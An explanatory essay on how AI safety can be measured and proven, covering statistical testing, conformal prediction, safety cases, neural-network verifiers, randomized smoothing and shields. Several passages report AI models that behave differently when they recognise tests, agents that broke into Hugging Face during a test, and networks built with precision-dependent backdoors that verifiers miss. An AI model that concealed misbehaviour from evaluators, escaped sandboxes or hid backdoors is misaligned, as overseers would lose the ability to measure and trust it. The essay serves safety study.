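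Redundancy can make a system far more reliable if its parts fail independently. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, presumably because programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Nobody can check independence for very reliable systems either. If joint failures happened once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal one.

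AI developers face the same problem when they combine safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection, including monitoring and sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can reach), so that others can help if one fails. This is sensible engineering, but developers can't simply multiply the layers' failure rates to get a tiny overall rate, because a model clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be better at fooling the monitor.

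These results don't show that proofs work better in practice. Butler and Finelli note that experiments can't settle whether formal verification works better than redundancy at such low failure rates, for the same reason that experiments can't measure the rates. The case for proof has to be that it covers the rare inputs too, provided its assumptions hold.

### What breaks the sum for AI

The rule of three applies only if the failure probability is fixed and the trials resemble actual use. In a mailing-list discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini defends RAND's conclusion but points out that it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". AI systems can violate this assumption in at least four ways.

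Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and say they know of no way to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. If the 3,000 loan applications came from a boom year and a recession then changes who applies and who repays, the bank can no longer rely on its bound of 0.1 per cent.

Attackers choose their inputs. A chatbot might give dangerous instructions only when a prompt contains one odd phrase, which occurs in one of every billion ordinary prompts. Three million random prompts without a failure would correctly support an upper bound of one failure per million prompts for ordinary users. But an attacker who found the phrase could use it to make the chatbot fail every time, and could also post it online.

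Strictly, the count of failure-free trials goes back to zero each time developers update a model, because the new model is a different system. Most people would still treat the old record as some evidence, but it's hard to justify how much it should count. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about ordinary bug fixes, which can introduce new faults that might do any amount of harm. Retraining a network changes many of its weights at once, so there is even less reason to assume that everything else still works as before.

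Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary uses, but recognises nine out of ten tests and never misbehaves in those. In 3,000 tests it will misbehave about three times instead of thirty. If it recognises every test, it will not misbehave at all, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound further without changing the true rate.

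There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that special training cut the rate at which OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

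A year later OpenAI proposed guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress. This is a reasonable precaution, but it mostly catches models that mention the test in their written reasoning. A developer reading that reasoning can't count how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

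A proof avoids two of these four problems. If it covers every input in a set, attackers gain nothing by choosing among those inputs, and it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise a test. But the set may be as small as the region around one image described earlier, and real inputs may lie outside it. A proof about particular weights also no longer applies once the developer changes them.

### Conformal prediction

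Some methods combine a mathematical theorem with random sampling. Conformal prediction, a widely used example, gives a range or set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

Suppose a bank uses a network to estimate home values, and has 99 recent sales that were not used in training. To get ranges that are right 90 per cent of the time, the bank does the following.

1. For each of the 99 homes, it computes the error, meaning the gap between the network's estimate and the sale price.
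2. It sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest. Say this is £40,000.
3. For the next home, it reports the network's estimate plus or minus £40,000.

The proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 homes (the 99 known ones and the new one) was equally likely. The new home's error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. So it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest (ties can only raise this chance), in which case it is no larger than £40,000. In general, with n known cases and a permitted error rate α, the bank would take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

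The proof assumes nothing about the network, which makes the method attractive for learned systems. A terrible network gets the same guarantee, but its ranges will be too wide to be useful.

The theorem guarantees coverage on average across homes, not for any particular home. Suppose one home in ten is a farm and the rest are flats, and the network values every flat to within £40,000 but gets every farm badly wrong. The ranges then contain the price of 90 per cent of homes but of no farms, so a farmer who reads "90 per cent" next to her valuation would be badly misled. The bank could repeat the procedure using only farm sales, but it would need enough of them, and the range may still be wrong for an unusual farm, such as one with a vineyard.

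The average is also taken over possible samples of 99 sales, so an unlucky sample can give ranges that are too narrow for every later customer, although a larger sample makes this less likely. Exchangeability fails for many of the same reasons as the rule of three. If house prices crash after the 99 sales, or sellers learn which photographs fool the network, the new homes no longer resemble the old ones.

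Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It gives a guarantee about that one input, but only with a stated level of confidence.

### Combining proofs and tests

If proofs and tests miss different things, it makes sense to use each where it works best. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets engineers do this for machines with learned parts. They split the system into components and write a contract for each, stating what the component guarantees and under what assumptions. They can support a contract with a Lean proof, simulator tests, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then calculates what the contracts and evidence imply for the whole system and records the source of each piece of evidence.

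One of their two examples is an emergency braking system that has to keep a car from getting too close to the one ahead. It measures the distance with three sensors:

- a radar, whose maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough,
- a laser, whose maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow,
- a camera with a learned system, which has no guarantee.

The system uses the median, the middle one of the three readings. The median is never higher or lower than both the radar and laser readings, so when those two are accurate, it is accurate too, however wrong the camera is. Vin and colleagues could therefore prove that the distance is accurate in these conditions without proving anything about the network.

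These conditions made up 35 per cent of the situations in the simulation, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, they could claim with 99.8 per cent confidence that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent, compared with 91.55 per cent when they tested the whole system. The combined method did better after 15 minutes than whole-system testing did after eight hours.

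The other example is a drone that must fly along a wall in the wind without getting too close to the wall or the ground. Here the proofs and the sensor guarantees covered 53 per cent of situations.

| | Testing the whole system | Proofs and tests combined | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | at least 91.55% | at least 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone | at least 99.61% | at least 99.81% | 99.9% |

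Ordinary testing puts an upper bound of 0.39 per cent on the drone's failure rate, and the combined method lowers that bound to 0.19 per cent. The tool counts every situation that the proof covers as a success without simulating it, so the same eight hours give about twice as many trials. Under the rule of three, doubling the number of trials halves the bound, which helps to explain the difference.

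These guarantees are still modest. A braking system that might fail in one of every twenty situations is far too unreliable for a real car. More testing could improve the bound, but not beyond 99 per cent, because the researchers assumed only that the brakes slow the car as expected at least 99 per cent of the time. The sensor guarantees are also assumptions, and the test results are valid only for the simulated system. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Any proof about physical behaviour faces the problem of how closely its model must match the real world.

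The method does make updates easier. If the manufacturer retrains the camera's network, the proof about the median still holds because it does not rely on the camera. The manufacturer has to repeat only the tests for the other 65 per cent of situations.

### Safety cases

ScenicProver's output is a small example of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. A safety case for the braking system would start with the claim that the car keeps its distance and split it into smaller claims about the sensors, the filter and the brakes, until each has its own evidence. A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately.

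*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable AI models to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI took up the idea after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

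This call matters because training can be dangerous if a model can act on real computers while it learns. A safety case written only before release comes too late to address that danger. According to The Indian Express, however, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the company's later use or sale of the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could veto the training run. Managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives them a reason to take it seriously, but they would still be judging their own company's work.

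By 18 November, OpenAI had reported introducing safety cases. Twelve days later, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it proposed that developers across the industry be required to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

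How much a safety case establishes depends on the evidence in it. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. For example, OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes it uses for training. This is better than random testing, because the models search for weaknesses as an attacker would. But if they find none, no equivalent of the rule of three can turn that result into a failure rate, and the next model may be a better attacker than any that tried.

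## What can be proven about a neural network itself?

Vin and colleagues proved that their car's distance reading is accurate without proving anything about the camera's network. Other researchers try to prove things about networks directly, which is possible in principle because a network is only arithmetic with known weights. A statement such as "this output is never negative for these inputs" is exact, even if nobody understands how the network works. It is hard to find statements that are both useful and provable.

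### Local robustness

The property usually proven is local robustness, which for an image classifier means that no change smaller than ε to a given image alters the predicted class. A guarantee of this is called a robustness certificate. Researchers became interested in local robustness because attackers can often change a network's answer by altering an image too slightly for people to see.

The permitted changes are usually very small. A digital image stores brightness values from 0 to 255, and an ε of 2/255 allows each value to move up or down by at most two levels. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 such values, so even this small region can contain about 10²¹⁴⁷ different images.

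A certificate does not establish whether the original answer was right, as with the misread stop sign earlier. It also covers only small numerical changes to the input. Turning a sign by ten degrees or putting a sticker on it changes some pixels by far more than two levels, although a driver would still recognise the sign.

Researchers can specify more realistic changes, but so far only modest ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmarks in the field's annual contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In one benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly while looking at an object, by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, so a proof covers only the slants that network can produce.

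A few specifications are closer to what users want. A bank could ask for a proof that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never turns an approval into a refusal. The contest includes a version of this property, called monotonicity, for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. In another benchmark, the task is to determine whether a safety property holds for every state a controlled machine can be in, within fixed bounds. Its networks have at most six inputs and about 4,000 parameters (weights and other fitted numbers).

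### Bounding the output of a small network

A network with two inputs is enough to show how verifiers work. Suppose x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and each may change by up to 0.1. The network computes:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.7

ReLU, a fixed function used in many networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If y is the right class's score minus the other class's score, the statement to prove is y ≥ 0.

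The simplest method replaces each number with an interval that contains all its possible values.

1. x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [−0.1, 0.1].
2. x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ therefore both lie in [0.8, 1.2]. These are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone.
3. h₁ + h₂ lies in [1.6, 2.4].
4. y lies in [−0.1, 0.7].

Because the interval includes negative numbers, the verifier has to return "unknown". But both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged here, so h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ and y = 2x₁ − 1.7. This lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the statement is true. The intervals are too wide because h₁ is smallest when x₂ = 0.1 and h₂ is smallest when x₂ = −0.1, and x₂ can't be both at once.

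The method is sound but incomplete. Better methods, such as CROWN, carry formulas in x₁ and x₂ through the network instead of plain intervals. In this example, x₂ would cancel, giving the exact range.

Formulas stop being exact when the input to a ReLU could be positive or negative, because the function bends at 0. The verifier then has to bound the function between straight lines. If the input z lies between −1 and 1, the best upper line is (z + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Each layer can add to the errors from earlier layers, so the bounds tend to get looser in deep networks.

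### Branch and bound

A verifier that gets "unknown" can split the problem into smaller ones and check each separately, a method called branch and bound. In the example, it could split the range of x₂ at 0. When x₂ is between −0.1 and 0, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 and x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.8, so y is at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1.7 = 0. The other half, where x₂ is between 0 and 0.1, gives the same bound. The two halves cover every input, so the statement is proven.

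The verifier has to choose its splits well. If it had split the range of x₁ instead, the lower half would have given −0.1 again.

Splitting inputs works poorly for images, which have thousands of inputs, so many verifiers split on neurons instead. For a ReLU whose input could have either sign, they consider the positive and negative cases separately. Once every ReLU has a fixed sign, the network is a simple linear formula and the verifier can find its exact minimum. Such a verifier is complete, meaning that it can eventually settle every question of this kind, which no method can do for arbitrary programs. But n uncertain neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons. Good bounds rule out most of these cases in large groups, and the verifier's speed depends largely on how well they do this.

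Probably no method can avoid this growth on every network. Katz and colleagues showed in their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex that the problem is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

One of the contest's benchmarks shows the connection by turning logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means setting every variable to true (1) or false (0) so that a list of conditions holds, such as "a or b or not c". A neuron can represent this condition as ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, but the network can rule out these values by computing x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample to the network's specification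 is then a solution to the puzzle, so proving the specification means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

In 2025 the verifier PyRAT solved all 50 of the solvable puzzles but proved only 9 of the 50 unsolvable ones to be unsolvable. A verifier can solve a puzzle with one correct guess, but to prove that a puzzle is unsolvable it has to rule out every possible solution.

### What current verifiers can handle

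The best-known test problem is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft. Settling one property used to take from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 three tools settled all 186 of the contest's ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47.

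The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 3,618 problems, on networks with between about a hundred and 138 million parameters. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines formula-based bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It had also won in 2025. These are its results on some of the benchmarks that year, from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*:

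| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proven | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
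| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem for VGG16 but only 62.5 per cent of those for transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, while the transformer benchmark's designers removed most problems that were easy to prove or disprove. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a verifier would succeed on a typical image.

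Transformers, the type of network used in chatbots, are also harder to bound because they contain more complicated functions than ReLU. The transformers in the contest have two or three layers and classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Their designers kept them small so that verifiers might be able to handle them. The largest language models have many more layers and billions of parameters or more.

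### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. Kaulen trained six networks with recent methods and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Ladner and colleagues reproduce his results. CIFAR-10 consists of small images in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

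| Images and ε | Network | Correct | Correct and proven robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

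Kaulen calls these networks state of the art, though the contest did not compare them with networks built by others. Ordinary networks classify well over 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so guaranteeing resistance to changes of eight brightness levels means a large loss of accuracy.

The two networks in the first pair are difficult to compare because α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33 per cent of the images for the wide one. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy, but if it is robust on all of those images, its true robust accuracy is about 75 per cent, and it may well be the more robust of the two. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN spent about 35 days of computing on images it could not decide before timing out.

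Certified accuracy is a test result, like Tegmark's 82 per cent. Each new image needs its own proof, and a proof that takes a thousand seconds is too slow to use while driving.

Some network designs allow proofs that take very little computation. Developers can build a network so that the margin between its top two scores never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. If L is 1 and the margin is 0.6, no change smaller than 0.6 can alter the answer, and a single run of the network is enough to establish this. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to models with billions of parameters, far larger than any network in the contest. But the approach works only for networks designed this way from the start, so it can't certify an existing model.

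### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies mentioned earlier, works with almost any classifier because it doesn't need access to the weights. If the most common answer wins by a wide margin, a small change to the input can't overturn it.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter turned this into a precise guarantee in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability that it gets the second most common one. The answer then stays the same for every change smaller than:

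R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible classifier. According to *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), Cohen and colleagues derived the certificate using the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the probability of the top answer falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − r/σ), and that of its rival rises from Φ(−1.28) to Φ(−1.28 + r/σ). They meet at 50 per cent when r/σ = 1.28, which gives r = 0.64 again.

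Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each value in an image runs from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a distance of 0.64 could change one of the 3,072 values in a small image by 0.64, or all of them by about 0.012, which is roughly three brightness levels.

The user has to estimate pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If all 10,000 copies in a sample get the same answer, then by the rule of three pA is at least 0.9997 with 95 per cent confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.7. Doubling that radius with the same noise would take almost a trillion copies, even if they all got the same answer. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise.

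The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, meaning the network plus the noise and the vote. If a company deploys the network without the noise and the vote, the certificate does not apply to the deployed system.

*LipNeXt* criticises smoothing because developers typically allow up to a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly certifying an input, which the paper considers unacceptable for security, and because each image needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs. The objection to the error rate seems overstated. A known error rate of one in a thousand is better than many safety-critical components can offer, and supposedly certain proofs can also fail in ways nobody has measured.

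The amount of computation required is a more serious problem, though it may be falling. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. They report that this cuts the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. Their method also doesn't require training the network on noisy images, which ordinary smoothing often needs and which can lower accuracy.

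### Certifying language models

The contest comes closest to chatbots with two sentence classifiers. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other handles medical questions. A large model turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers representing it. A separate small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the embedding.

To get a specification, the designers took a sentence, generated variations with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box that contains all their embeddings. The verifier has to prove that the small network puts every point in the box in the same class. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems in 2025, and in 60 per cent of them it found a point the network misclassifies.

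These counterexamples may be harmless, since a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence. The proofs cover only the small network, so the large model that produces the embeddings must be trusted without proof. A user may also phrase the question in a way that nobody generated, and its embedding may fall outside the box, where the proofs don't apply. The designers suggest using such a network to filter what reaches a larger model. This is realistic, but a proof about the filter doesn't cover the larger model's answers.

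Most certification methods are too slow for large language models or need access to their weights. *CluCERT* (2025) therefore uses smoothing, which doesn't require knowing the weights or architecture. But noise from a bell curve makes no sense for text, since no word lies 0.3 of the way from "cat" to "dog" in the way that a number can lie between two others.

One alternative is to delete words at random. Suppose a filter has to recognise harmful prompts, and an attacker may replace any 3 words in a prompt of 100. The filter looks at many copies, each with only 10 randomly chosen words left. The probability that a copy contains none of the 3 replaced words is:

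(90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73

The attacker can therefore change the result for at most about 27 per cent of copies. If the filter flags the original prompt as harmful in at least 78 per cent of copies, it will still flag the altered prompt in more than half.

However, ten random words often don't reveal what a prompt is about. If each copy kept 50 words instead, only 12 per cent would avoid the attacker's changes, and the guarantee would disappear. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker replaces at most three words, so it doesn't cover someone who rewrites the whole request or translates it into another language.

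*CluCERT* tries to get larger guarantees with less computation by keeping only the altered texts that preserve the original meaning, then calculating the certified radius for the filtered input. The filter is then part of the system, so it matters what an attacker can do to it.

### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier returns a verdict of "proven", it usually provides no evidence that others can check, so they have to trust the verifier.

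Verifiers make mistakes. In a 2025 contest benchmark of 50 properties, all of them false, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50, but NeuralSAT reported 12 as proven and CORA reported 18. NeuralSAT came second in the contest overall and CORA fourth. α,β-CROWN's developers designed this benchmark, which may have given them an advantage, but the other tools' proofs of false properties are still errors.

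A tool called NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties of the 100-class image classifiers as proven. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so their results conflict on at least 19 properties. The organisers scored the contest under two rules for accepting counterexamples. NNV came first on this benchmark under one rule, but under the other, 19 of its results counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. NNV includes a method based on conformal prediction. If it used that method here, as seems likely, some of the results listed as proven were only statistical guarantees.

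The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, was written by an AI system, Anthropic's Claude Code, which its developers used for about two months. The new tool beat nearly all the established ones, but its high score doesn't prove that it is sound. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a proof with every "proven" verdict. A small proof checker could then check that proof, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics.

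The rounding described earlier can make even a flawless verifier wrong about the network in use. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard showed in 2021 how to exploit a verifier that uses a different numerical precision from the deployed network. In the same year, Zombori and colleagues built a network that causes numerical errors in the optimisation software that many complete verifiers rely on, so that the verifiers miss a hidden backdoor.

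Szász and colleagues built the deceptive networks described earlier using neurons such as one that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. They connected this neuron to a network that reads handwritten digits, so that one of the two results makes the network give wrong answers. The same weights classify 98.11 per cent of digits correctly at one precision and 0.11 per cent at the other.

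Other backdoors depend on the order in which numbers are added, which can vary with the processor, the software library and even the number of images in a batch. One network worked normally in seven of eight environments and failed almost completely in the eighth. Six of the ten verifier set-ups missed the backdoor. Another network worked normally in all eight environments but could still fail on an untested computer, and all ten set-ups missed its backdoor.

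These attacks require someone to build a malicious network, but a milder form of the problem also affects networks built in good faith. The organisers of the 2025 contest found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026 they specified fixed software versions and ruled that a near-miss counterexample earns full points but can't refute another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore both earn points for opposite results on the same problem. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule can settle such borderline cases independently of the implementation.

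Szász and colleagues have no general solution, but they note that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if it always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier follows exactly the same order and rounding rules. The assumptions in the four-part claim would then have to specify the processor, the library and the batch size, and a routine software update could invalidate the proof.

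### Proofs that use an explanation

The methods described so far bound a network's arithmetic without using an explanation of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) uses such an explanation to shorten the proof. It also proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy across all inputs, which is a different property from local robustness.

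One study examined small one-layer transformers that read a list of numbers and return the largest. Suppose each list has four whole numbers from 0 to 63. One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ lists, which is about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64.

Suppose someone has studied the weights and believes that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A verifier could then calculate how much more attention each number gets than each smaller one, which takes only a few thousand comparisons. It would also have to bound how much the other numbers could distort the output in the worst case. This proof is much shorter, but the accuracy it guarantees is usually lower than the true accuracy.

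*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the verifier as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The explanation doesn't have to be trusted, because the bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, although it will then probably be too low to be useful. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore evidence that the explanation is faithful, which is hard to establish by other means. The paper cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) as further examples of the method.

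The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and what remains looks like noise. Suppose there are 100 leftover terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1 or less. But a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which could make the total as large as 1. In a deep network, these allowances grow from layer to layer until the bound is useless.

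Gross and colleagues' transformers also lack some standard parts of a language model, and the proofs didn't reveal anything substantially new about how the transformers work. For larger models, the researchers suggest estimating the typical error instead of bounding the worst one. That might scale much better, but it would no longer be a proof, and an attacker would look for inputs on which the errors don't cancel.

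## Can the outputs be checked instead of the network?

Even a transformer with only two or three layers is still difficult to verify, so a useful proof about a whole chatbot is probably a long way off. Such a proof may be unnecessary if every output has to pass a check before it takes effect. Engineers can then assume that the network might do anything and prove something about the check instead. How much protection this gives depends on the kind of output, since a steering command is much easier to check than a paragraph of advice.

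### Shields

A shield is a verified component that blocks or replaces a learned system's actions when they would break a rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. The learned system that controls the valve is meant to save energy, but it isn't given the relationship between the water level and the heater's consumption.

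The shield has to intervene before the water reaches an unsafe level, because once the valve opens, up to 6 litres can flow in before it can close again. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank to 100, so the shield forbids opening it at any level above 93. Similarly, once the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before it can reopen, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4.

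For more complicated rules, a program calculates these limits by treating the problem as a game. The environment can make any move that the model of the tank allows, and the shield permits only actions after which it can still avoid breaking a rule. The main advantage of shields is that the proof does not depend on how the network chooses its actions, so the game for the tank has 602 states however large the network that controls the valve is. However, the shield has to stay in place after training, because the network may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself.

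The proof depends on the model of the tank. If a faulty pump delivers 3 litres per second, the shield will still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow within three seconds. Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the model as a win for the shield, because a shield only has to work in environments that match its model.

### A safe following distance

Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, has proposed a rule for cars that a shield could enforce. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Their specification is that a car following RSS never causes an accident. They don't promise that it will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it.

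Part of this is not hitting the car in front. In the worst case, the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car speeds up during its reaction time before braking. The smallest safe gap is then:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v and u are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time, b is the minimum braking assumed for the rear car, and B is the maximum braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, any gap is safe.

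Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared.

1. During the reaction time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.125 metres to stop.
3. The car in front needs 20²/16 = 25 metres to stop.
4. The smallest safe gap is 10.25 + 55.125 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

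Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that if a car responds this way whenever the gap becomes unsafe, it never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proves this in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion.

Suppose the rear car reaches a patch of ice and can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It needs 73.5 metres to stop instead of 55.125, so the safe gap is about 58.8 metres. If it has kept a gap of 40.4 metres, it will hit the car in front at about 38 kilometres per hour. The theorem still holds, because it assumes that the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, which is false on this ice.

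Ice under both cars would be less dangerous. If the car in front can't brake harder than 3 metres per second squared either, a gap of 17.1 metres is enough. The danger comes from a difference in grip between two stretches of road or two sets of tyres, which is hard to measure from a moving car.

One response is to choose very cautious numbers. In the first example, the rear car would need a gap of 65.4 metres if the car in front could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. But the car would then have to detect ice, probably with a learned system, so the verified rule would depend on an unverified network for one of its numbers.

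### Shields that learn their model from data

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) points out that most shields require knowledge of how the environment behaves, which is "seldom met in practice". When developers don't know the probabilities, the simplest remedy is to estimate them from observed frequencies. If an action led to a crash in none of 100 trials, the estimated risk is zero, but by the rule of three the true risk could be as high as 3 per cent.

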